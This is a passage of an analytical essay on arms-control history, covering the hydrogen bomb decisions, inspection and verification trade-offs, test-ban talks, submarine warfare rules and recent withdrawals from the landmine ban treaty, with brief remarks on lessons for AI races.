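Preparing for a rival's breakout matters because it shortens the lead the rival can gain. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it had about eight months before the United States tested in the atmosphere again. The 1963 readiness safeguard, which kept the United States prepared to resume atmospheric testing, would have shortened any such lead in future. Inspection can also help by detecting a breakout sooner, though it carries security risks of its own.

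The model leaves out false alarms. Because its punishment is permanent, one false alarm would end an agreement that both sides had kept. With a five per cent chance of a false alarm each quarter, such an agreement would last five years on average. A more forgiving rule would make the agreement more likely to survive mistakes, but it would also punish real cheating less.

The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker with fixed preferences. Leaders face elections, legislatures and armed services, and as Jervis points out, they cannot bind their successors. The model leaves out third countries, such as France during the test moratorium. Formal models of an AI race have to make similar simplifications.

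Finally, the condition describes a state that trusts its rival and is tempted to cheat. It leaves out the loss a state suffers when it trusts a rival that cheats, which Jervis thinks drives the security dilemma most strongly. That loss was central to the argument over the hydrogen bomb.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device. In response, Teller and others called for a "super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to fuse heavy hydrogen. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman had apparently not heard of the idea before early October. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, was soon pressing him for a crash programme.

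The AEC consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), which met on 29 and 30 October under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The eight members present thought a concerted national effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They saw no limit to its power except the difficulty of delivering it. None of them would endorse a high-priority programme.

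Under their advice, the country would have held back from one weapon while strengthening the atomic arsenal that was supposed to make it unnecessary. They wanted the AEC to study ways of producing more fissile material and to put more effort into battlefield atomic weapons. They also strongly favoured work on "boosters", which use a small amount of fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

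The members disagreed about how binding the commitment should be. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed a majority annex saying that the super should never be produced. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They argued that American work on the super would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that restraint might set an example. If the Soviets built one and used it, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs.

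In a minority annex, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon even more sharply, as "an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that Truman invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. Even without inspectors, they thought, the United States could very probably detect another country's test, and it could retaliate with its atomic bombs if someone broke the pledge.

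In Jervis's terms, the majority thought the United States could accept the risk of holding back alone. Fermi and Rabi proposed holding back as long as the Soviet Union did, and they had a way to find out if it stopped holding back. Both annexes considered a Soviet lead in hydrogen bombs tolerable.

Supporters of the super rejected that judgment. Herbert York, a physicist who later ran the Livermore laboratory, describes their case in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. They held that a Soviet super was only a matter of time, so forgoing an American one was at best "a deliberate decision to become a second-class power". Opponents replied that the United States could not persuade others to hold back unless it did so itself.

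### What Truman decided

Truman asked a committee of three whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. AEC chairman David Lilienthal opposed it, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson wanted it, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson was undecided. According to OUPblog, Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' recommendation to Truman without going through the other two. The committee met Truman on 31 January 1950, for seven minutes by Lilienthal's timing. Truman had already made up his mind. By a well-known account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and concluded that he had no choice.

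The Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman also needed to know whether they would if the United States held back, and how much a Soviet lead would hurt. The General Advisory Committee had addressed the second question directly. But for someone who expects disaster from falling behind, a modest chance that the rival will go ahead is reason enough to act, as in the stag hunt with a loss of −7. Supporters of the bomb did expect disaster, and two years later the acting defence secretary still thought it would be "disastrous" if the Russians got thermonuclear weapons first (Foster, in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*).

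Truman presented his decision on the hydrogen bomb as a small step. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he said he had directed the AEC "to continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In his letter to Lilienthal he asked only whether the weapon was feasible, but Foster's memorandum shows that he also ordered work to begin at the same time on the bomb's casing and the aircraft to carry it. On the same day he ordered a review of American strategy, which led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. *NSC 68* quotes a warning that a feasibility programme might prejudge more fundamental decisions. In early March, before the review was finished, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort to develop the bomb.

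Truman also faced domestic pressure to go ahead. The secret debate had reached the newspapers by mid-January, and he complained that he was "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment". But History Today doubts that he ever seriously considered another answer. The pressure probably affected the timing more than the outcome, since Truman seems to have accepted the argument about the Russians.

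Soviet writers do not cite Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb as a stimulus for their own programme, according to a research note in *International Security* on declassified information about Soviet tests. Soviet decisions seem to have had internal causes. York finds that both countries began high-priority work at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. If so, an American refusal to develop the bomb, announced in January 1950, would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme by itself.

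American restraint might have slowed the Soviet hydrogen bomb program. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union matched its design only in November 1955. York thinks the Soviets would probably have taken much longer without the American test. They learned from it that a far better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to how that design worked. The majority had doubted that the Soviets would have the weapon within a decade. They were wrong, but the United States had tested first, and nobody knows how long the Soviets would have taken otherwise.

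### The proposal to forgo the first test

A second chance to stop came in 1952, when American scientists had a promising design but had not yet tested it. The State Department had set up a panel of consultants on disarmament, whose five members included Oppenheimer, the engineer Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency (U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament*, 1952). In early May the panel made Oppenheimer chairman, asked for the political scientist McGeorge Bundy as secretary and broadened its terms of reference (U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Files*).

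This group produced a proposal for a standstill. The United States would postpone its test, planned for 1 November at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific, and seek an agreement with Moscow that neither side would explode a hydrogen bomb. Bush argued that this agreement needed no inspectors, because each side would know at once if the other broke it.

The proposal was strong by the standards of the repeated game. The General Advisory Committee had found in 1949 that only an actual test could show whether a design worked, so a ban on tests would have blocked a step that neither country could skip. American planners expected about five megatons from a device that weighed some 80 tons and was not a usable weapon. They thought hydrogen bombs could not enter the stockpile until about 18 months after a successful test. A country that broke the standstill with a similar device would have revealed the violation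 long before it had a usable weapon, and its rival could have used that time to catch up.

Detecting an explosion is easier than working out what exploded. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device that used some fusion and was much less powerful than the American one. According to the *International Security* note, people outside the Soviet Union long misjudged its design and yield. Under a standstill, the two sides could have argued for years about whether such a test was a breach. They would also have had to decide what to do about boosted atomic bombs, which the United States intended to build.

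Accepting the standstill also meant that the United States would give up a lead it could see and risk a Soviet lead that it feared but could not confirm. American scientists were ready to test, but officials knew much less about the Soviet programme. Even if the Soviets did not cheat, postponement would waste the American advantage if they were close behind, or give them time to catch up if they were far behind.

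The government went ahead on 1 November, three days before a presidential election, and the device, named Mike, yielded about ten megatons. Bundy, who later became Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the hydrogen bomb decision had been a missed chance for arms control. Neither government had asked the other whether it would stop. Bundy had a personal interest in the argument as the panel's former secretary, but he is right on this point. The record shows that American officials did not trust the Soviet Union enough to make an offer, though we cannot tell from it how Stalin would have answered one.

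### Dafoe on military competition

A more general theory treats the hydrogen bomb as one instance of a long-run pattern. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies compete for wealth and power, and those that adopt technologies that make them stronger tend to survive and spread. Over time, this competition pushes societies towards the same powerful technologies, whatever their citizens would have chosen without rivals.

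This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than the reverse. Critics mostly use the term as an insult. Dafoe tried to defend the plausible part of the view under certain conditions, the most important of which is the scale of analysis. Competition may leave few options across many societies and long periods, but a historian studying one laboratory or government closely will find real choices.

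Both superpowers had tested powerful hydrogen bombs within about six years of Truman's decision, roughly as the theory would predict. But individual choices mattered over a shorter period. A standstill in 1952 might have delayed the Soviet weapon by several years, and a delay that long is valuable to people who want time to negotiate, even if the weapon eventually arrives.

The strength of the competition matters too. *Technological Change and the International System* found faster adoption in periods when power was spread more widely, which suggests that the pressure Dafoe describes rises and falls. The Cold War does not fit this pattern neatly, because two countries held most of the world's military power in 1950, yet their rivalry was intense enough to drive development of the hydrogen bomb. How threatened the leading states feel may matter as much as their number.

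Selection also worked differently in this case than it does among competing firms or animals. No country had lost a war for lack of a hydrogen bomb. Truman acted on a forecast of what would happen to a country without one, and forecasts can be wrong. States can therefore adopt a technology because they fear it would give a rival a decisive advantage, even when it would not.

Dotson (2015), writing about how citizens come to hold technocratic beliefs, cites research on the social processes that lead people to see certain technologies as unavoidable. On this view, such beliefs have an antidemocratic slant, since there is little point in debating something that will happen anyway. They can also be self-fulfilling. Galison and Bernstein open *In any light*, their history of the scientists' part in the superbomb, with the view that if the bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent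 it". If officials in two countries believe this, each will build the weapon and take the other's programme as proof. This is a good objection to claims of inevitability where officials have assumed the outcome instead of trying to find out what the rival would do, as in 1950, but a weaker one where the rival really is building the weapon for reasons of its own.

Military historians also question whether technology decides wars at all. Trevor Dupuy thought that innovation was important but had not by itself determined success on the battlefield. If he was right, a state that adopts a weapon late may lose much less than it fears, and competition rewards good organisation and tactics as much as machines. But he thought nuclear weapons might be an exception. The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* illustrates that exception with a photograph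 of the Mike hydrogen bomb test.

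## Why proving compliance can itself threaten security

Restraint between rivals is more stable when each side can quickly catch the other cheating. But few governments let a rival's inspectors look wherever they like, because an inspector who can confirm that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. This conflict between proving compliance and protecting military secrets is called the transparency-security trade-off.

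### A model of inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find the usual explanation for failed arms control, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can make its weapons programmes visible by opening its territory. They ask why states seldom open their territory in this way, given that arming is expensive (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016).

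Their model has two states in a dispute, a builder that may secretly work on a new weapon and a monitor that tries to find out. In each period the monitor either offers the builder a share of what they are disputing or takes a costly step, such as attacking or arming. The builder decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to work on the weapon. Inspectors make the monitor more likely to detect the work, but they may also improve its chances in a war.

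An agreement without inspectors is possible if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period's work produces the weapon, and k is the cost of that work. G is how much better off the builder is if it gets the weapon than if the monitor catches and punishes it. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the monitor can use it to reward the builder for complying. τ is the chance of detecting work that has not yet succeeded, and d is the discount factor. The left-hand side is the reward the builder could lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right-hand side is its expected profit from cheating.

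In an example with invented values, d is 0.9, λ is 0.2, k is 0.18 and S is 1. The monitor then needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting the work in each period if G is 4, and at least a 75 per cent chance if G is 5.

When spies and satellites cannot achieve this, the builder can admit inspectors, but the agreement must then meet a second condition, which is that the monitor must not learn so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. Suppose the builder's secrets rule out any inspection that would raise the chance of detection above 60 per cent. The two states can then agree on the less valuable weapon but not on the more valuable one.

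Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspectors learned only whether the builder was complying. The monitoring side would see any cheating as it began and could respond as well as if there had been no agreement.

### How rare arms control is

Coe and Vaynman measured the problem by military spending. Vaynman later catalogued about 225 agreements since 1713 in her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). That is roughly seven a decade, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her broad definition includes demilitarised zones, bans on particular weapons and terms that winners impose on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. But it covers only written agreements, so restraint overall is more common than this figure suggests.

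Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it does not mean that the trade-off caused 40 per cent of all arming.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Relying largely on research by Gregory Koblentz, they argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his own life. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. To be sure that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors had to search his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States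 invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war if Saddam could have proved Iraq's disarmament without endangering himself. This is probably too confident, since the United States was already trying to overthrow him and might not have stopped once it was satisfied about his weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, because conscripts could quickly expand an army and civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspection because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If France saw what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Inspection can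 therefore threaten a country's security even when an ally learns the result.

The INF Treaty shows that better methods can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded inspections of Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", until officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages and were made at the same Soviet plant. American engineers designed a sensor for the factory gate that could distinguish them by their second stages without anyone opening the canister. Coe and Vaynman also report that Soviet political leaders had by then decided that their generals were mostly hiding disorganisation. Some of the secrets that had blocked inspection for decades were embarrassing but had little military importance.

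### Technologies with civilian uses

Inspection is harder when a weapon resembles something civilians use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains that the difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more closely inspectors have to look. If the technology is widely used, they will also see many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

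They classified 24 technologies, some of them twice because they changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Agreements faced few obstacles. | 16 cases, including warships. States mostly relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including the production of nuclear fuel. States could accept intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements. |

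Inspections reveal less about a country's military when the inspected technology has few uses, as with nuclear energy. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so only inspectors can tell which it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector inside one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Most states have therefore been able to accept international inspection of their civilian plants.

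Space technology moved the other way. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections, because American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for. By the late 1970s satellites served many military and commercial purposes, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The United States refused but could not find an acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about other American space systems.

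These results are suggestive, but the two researchers made the classifications themselves, and the best and worst categories contain only seven cases between them. It is also hard to separate the causes of the superpowers' failure to freeze their missile forces in 1964 and their success in limiting them in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in how the Soviet Union based its military missiles, which it had begun to put in underground silos, where they no longer looked like space launchers. These changes happened in the same years, and both probably helped. Vaynman and Volpe also want their scheme to guide the control of newer technologies, including AI, where verifying any pause would raise both problems.

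### Bombs and earthquakes

Test-ban negotiators needed a way for inspectors to distinguish a bomb from an earthquake. The scientists from East and West who met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 as the Conference of Experts thought instruments could do most of this. They studied sampling the air for debris, listening for sound waves, recording ground tremors and picking up electromagnetic signals. Their report proposed 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America. They expected this network to detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons.

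The report was vague about who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified a visit. The Soviet Union wanted the host country to supply most of the staff and wanted a veto over inspections.

American confidence in the system lasted only a few months. In late 1958 a US Air Force office analysed data from Hardtack II, an American test series that included underground explosions. It concluded that earthquakes were harder to tell from explosions than the experts had thought, and that many more earthquakes resembled a small test, which meant the United States would need more inspections. Eisenhower's science advisers published the gist on 5 January 1959, and Soviet negotiators dismissed it as a diversion. In private the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, admitted that the change would look to the Soviets like "a breach of faith".

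The analysis was wrong. Burr and Montford recount that the Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists had challenged the figures, and some Air Force scientists had doubts, but the work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error. The United States had made an agreement harder to reach by hiding its own methods, even though neither side had let in any inspectors.

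### Muffled explosions

In August 1958, before the new data arrived, Teller was arguing that a country could muffle an underground test. The method, called decoupling, is to set off the bomb in a large cavity. The blast spreads into the empty space and puts less pressure on the surrounding rock, so the tremor is weaker. In September Teller suggested that this might cut the energy reaching the ground to a third or even a tenth. At a tenth, a 20-kiloton test would look like a two-kiloton one, well below the level at which the experts had promised reliable detection.

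Carson Mark of the Los Alamos laboratory disagreed with Teller at the time. Decoupling also requires a country to dig the cavity and put the rock somewhere. In June 1959 Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told senior officials that moving so much earth would be relatively easy to spot, although the Pentagon's representative was less sure. Teller's argument still mattered because it meant that no network of seismometers could completely rule out cheating.

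### Twenty inspections or three

In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested a way round the veto. The two sides would agree in advance on a number of inspections each year, so that nobody would have to vote on them. He thought the number need not be large, because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect".

The usual American figure in the early 1960s was 20 inspections a year. Officials reached it by planning to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 a year. The figure therefore depended on the estimated number of these tremors. If there had been 50, the same rule would have required only 10 inspections.

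The chance of catching a hidden test depended on the number of inspections. Suppose the Soviet Union hid five tests among 100 unidentified tremors, and inspectors picked sites at random and recognised any test they visited. With 20 inspections, they would have about a two in three chance of catching at least one test. With ten, the chance would be about two in five, and with three, about one in seven. Good intelligence about where to look would improve these odds.

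The Soviet Union usually offered three inspections. In late 1961, after it had broken the moratorium, it withdrew that offer and insisted that each country rely on its own instruments. By the end of 1962 Khrushchev was again prepared to accept two or three. The Kennedy administration had lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how inspections would work. Khrushchev did not raise his offer, and the talks on a complete ban failed.

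Khrushchev called inspection espionage and later admitted that it would have exposed Soviet weakness. American analysts similarly thought, in a secret 1963 paper cited by Coe and Vaynman, that Moscow mainly feared that access to its territory would help the United States find targets for a strike on Soviet forces. The Soviet Union had, however, accepted inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where it had no such forces to hide.

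Khrushchev's suspicion also had some basis, since Eisenhower and his advisers valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. But two or three visits would already have admitted some foreigners, and by 1962 American satellites had identified the main Soviet space-launch sites, which the military also used for missiles. It is hard to see what danger five or six visits would have added, unless Khrushchev expected the number to keep growing.

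### A real obstacle or a convenient one

There is good evidence that some Americans used verification as an excuse. In January 1959 Eisenhower and his advisers discussed the "propaganda mileage" in the moratorium and doubted that the Soviets would ever accept a genuine agreement. They wanted any breakdown to be over the control system. Later in the Cold War, according to Coe and Vaynman, American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted at home, because they expected the Soviets to refuse and take the blame.

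Others were sincere. In March 1959 Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, was willing to accept an "imperfect" system, since Eisenhower wanted only a reasonable level of deterrence. Kennedy's willingness to lower the quota is stronger evidence of sincerity, because a president looking for an excuse would have had no reason to compromise with the Soviets. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the country ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

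The 1963 treaty is inconclusive evidence for the trade-off. It left out underground tests and so removed the need for inspectors, as the trade-off predicts. But once the other tests were banned, the American laboratories and armed forces most wanted to keep underground ones, so a government that cared only about weapons development might have signed the same treaty.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off produced the domestic opposition. Without the trade-off, they say, the two governments could have adopted whatever level of monitoring satisfied the most sceptical group. This does not explain the opposition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to continue testing to keep American weapons superior and so would not have been satisfied even by perfect proof that the Soviets had stopped.

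On balance, verification was a real obstacle to agreement between Kennedy and Khrushchev, but many of the treaty's American opponents also found it a convenient argument. The obstacle and the argument reinforced each other, because a treaty needed the Senate's consent and conservative senators demanded a system without gaps. By the time five nuclear powers signed a comprehensive ban in 1996, monitoring had improved greatly, and according to Burr and Montford it could detect tests above one kiloton with high probability. Senate Republicans still blocked the treaty, and George W. Bush attacked it as impossible to verify.

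### The tunnel experiment

The argument is now about explosions far smaller than those that worried the negotiators in 1958. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China in February 2026 of carrying out decoupled, low-yield nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020.

The United States has since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate such a test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 1 October 2026). The experiment was meant to help American analysts recognise the kind of secret testing that DiNanno alleged.

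Research of this kind avoids the trade-off, because better instruments raise the chance of detection without sending anyone into China. But a conventional explosion can imitate a nuclear one, so a weak tremor may not reveal what caused it. Inspectors at the site might be able to tell. The 1996 treaty provides for such visits, but it has never entered into force.

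## How war and new threats end restraint: submarines, landmines and lapsed treaties

Even a verifiable agreement usually lets a government withdraw if it thinks its security is at stake. Under the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Almost the same words appear in later nuclear treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the INF Treaty and New START.

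The state that wants to leave is the only judge of whether its supreme interests are in danger, so the clause is less strict than it sounds. North Korea relied on it in January 2003, when it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and blamed American threats. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines, lets a party withdraw without claiming an emergency, as long as it gives six months' notice and explains its reasons. But if the party is at war when the six months are up, it remains bound until the war ends. The Arms Control Association mentions both conditions in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. The convention is therefore easier to leave in peacetime than the nuclear treaties and much harder to leave in wartime. This makes sense because armies mainly want landmines once fighting has started, and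 a ban that lapsed then would protect hardly anyone.

The wartime rule, however, gives a government that expects to need mines a reason to leave the treaty before anyone attacks it. If Russia had invaded Lithuania in the autumn of 2025, after Lithuania had given notice but before the six-month notice period had ended, Lithuania would have remained bound by the treaty for the rest of the war.

### Submarines and merchant ships

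Limits on how a state may use a weapon do little to constrain it in peacetime, so war is their first real test. The rules on submarine warfare broke down in the Second World War. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 required submarines to follow the same rules as surface warships when dealing with merchant ships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a safe place, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats on the open sea did not normally count as a safe place. Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. A separate agreement that year repeated it word for word, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*, an entry in a Swedish legal database, lists 53 parties.

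Submarines could hardly obey these rules and still be useful. According to HistoryNet's review of *Execute Against Japan*, a history of the American decision, a submarine had too few men to board and search ships, and on the surface a single gun could sink it. Britain had armed its merchant ships in the First World War. Hyman Rickover, then a young naval officer, pointed out in 1935 that the rules protected armed and unarmed merchant ships alike, and predicted that states would ignore them. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past weapons limits by an American think tank, also attributes the rules' failure to the difficulty of complying. States held back at first but abandoned that restraint once they discovered the difficulty.

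The United States abandoned restraint in submarine warfare within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, sent the order "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare", which allowed American submarines to sink merchant ships without warning. The United States had entered the First World War partly because German submarines were doing the same.

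The navy had been working towards the order for a year before Pearl Harbor. A war plan of December 1940 allowed fleet commanders to close areas of sea to merchant ships, but not to sink those that entered. In February 1941 Stark told Thomas Hart, the commander in the Far East, that he could assume Japan's military controlled all merchant shipping in such areas. By September, Stark and his chief planner had decided to authorise unrestricted warfare as soon as war broke out, without waiting for a Japanese violation that would let them call it retaliation. On 27 November Stark told Hart to expect the order.

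Few people took part in this decision. The General Board, a group of senior naval officers, had rejected a similar proposal from the Naval War College in March 1941, but Stark kept it. According to Wisecup's (2010) review of *Execute Against Japan*, Stark did not raise the matter before the war because he knew that the State Department would never agree. No document shows that President Roosevelt or his navy secretary discussed the order, although HistoryNet's reviewer finds it hard to believe that Roosevelt knew nothing. Stark could act almost alone because the submarines already existed and an order was enough to change how they were used.

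The rules still affected the campaign. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) shows that American submarine crews had never trained for unrestricted warfare. Many officers thought the law would treat them as pirates if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning, so they had practised cautious attacks on warships. American submarines sank only 180 ships by the end of 1942, compared with 603 in 1944. Faulty torpedoes, which the navy did not fully fix until October 1943, probably contributed more to the slow start than the training did. By the end of the war the submarines had sunk 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totalling nearly 4.8 million tons. Japan had begun the war with about 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping. The blockade cut off its oil and helped to starve its soldiers and civilians.

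The rules survived the war as law. The navy never changed its own rulebook, and the edition it reissued in April 1944 still listed Article 22 as binding on officers. After the war the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the 1936 agreement by having neutral ships sunk without warning. But it did not base his sentence on these breaches, because the Allies had broken the rules too. It cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, and testimony from the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war.

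### What the armed forces had planned for

Some limits held in the Second World War even between governments that were trying to destroy each other. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and chemical weapons, which the main powers in Europe did not use against each other on the battlefield. The strength of the rules does not explain where restraint lasted. Germany dropped the submarine limits in stages during the first year of the war, even though they were precise, recent and widely accepted. During that year, Britain and Germany also spent months avoiding deliberate attacks on each other's cities, with no treaty on bombing cities in force.

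Legro argues that the culture of military organisations explains the pattern better than the balance of power or international norms. He uses "culture" to mean an armed service's settled beliefs about how to fight, which shape what it buys, how it trains and what it advises in a crisis. Dönitz's submarine arm planned to defeat Britain by sinking its merchant ships, so the rules conflicted with its whole strategy. The Royal Navy was built around battleships and saw submarines mainly as a weapon against warships, so it was able to follow the rules for longer and did so.

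The American case fits Legro's argument less well. One submarine captain wrote afterwards that his colleagues had prepared for "an orthodox, an ethical war" and that the order startled them as much as the Japanese attack. An observer in 1940 who judged by the crews' habits would have expected the United States to respect the limits. The argument works better if applied to the planners, who thought the rules impractical, but the General Board, which was also part of the navy's leadership, disagreed with them. When a service is divided, its culture does not determine the outcome. Japan's dependence on imported oil and food probably mattered more, because it made the country's merchant shipping a target of enormous military value.

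Legro's approach is still useful in practice, because a military service's war plans, purchases and exercises can reveal which limits it expects to break, sometimes well before its government has decided anything. An outsider would have learned more from Stark's letters to Hart than from the text of Article 22.

### The return of the landmine

Members of the Ottawa Convention promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. 122 countries signed it in December 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have since destroyed their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines.

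The recent treaty withdrawals began with cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. On 6 March 2025 Lithuania, citing the threat from Russia, became the first country to leave the 2008 convention on these weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals*, the International Committee of the Red Cross called the move "unprecedented" and said that leaving any such treaty "tears at the fabric" of the law of war. The landmine withdrawals followed within months, but Lithuania's example may not have caused them, since the governments involved all faced the same threat.

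In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention. They wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" to defend NATO's eastern border and promised to keep protecting civilians in war, according to the Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) records that the three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June and had left by the end of December. Finland's withdrawal took effect in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls these the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

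The convention still has 162 members. It had 165 in the spring of 2025, so at least two countries must have joined while the five were leaving.

Ukraine could not use the same route because it was already at war. In July 2025 it declared the convention suspended for the duration of the war. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the convention does not allow this. They have the better legal argument, since a right to suspend would make the wartime rule pointless. Ukraine's military argument is also strong. Its foreign ministry says that Russia, which is free to lay mines on a huge scale, has gained "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The restraint had already weakened in practice, because the United States agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines, at a time when nobody disputed that the convention applied.

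The five states that left have moved more slowly than their urgent language suggested. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, reports that Finland plans to buy one million mines for €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, adds that the government wants them made in Finland. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) dates full mine capability to the end of 2027, which seems inconsistent with production starting only in 2028. In early December 2026, Global Rift still described the eastern allies as planning to lay mines. They can legally use mines again, but those that destroyed their stocks now have to replace them.

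Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to Myanmar and Syria. The five withdrawals do not explain this increase, since the first took effect only in the last days of 2025.

### Why Norway stayed

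All five states that left the convention border Russia, and all five cited the worsening security situation. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, so a threatening neighbour alone does not explain which states left. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, publicly regretted Finland's decision.

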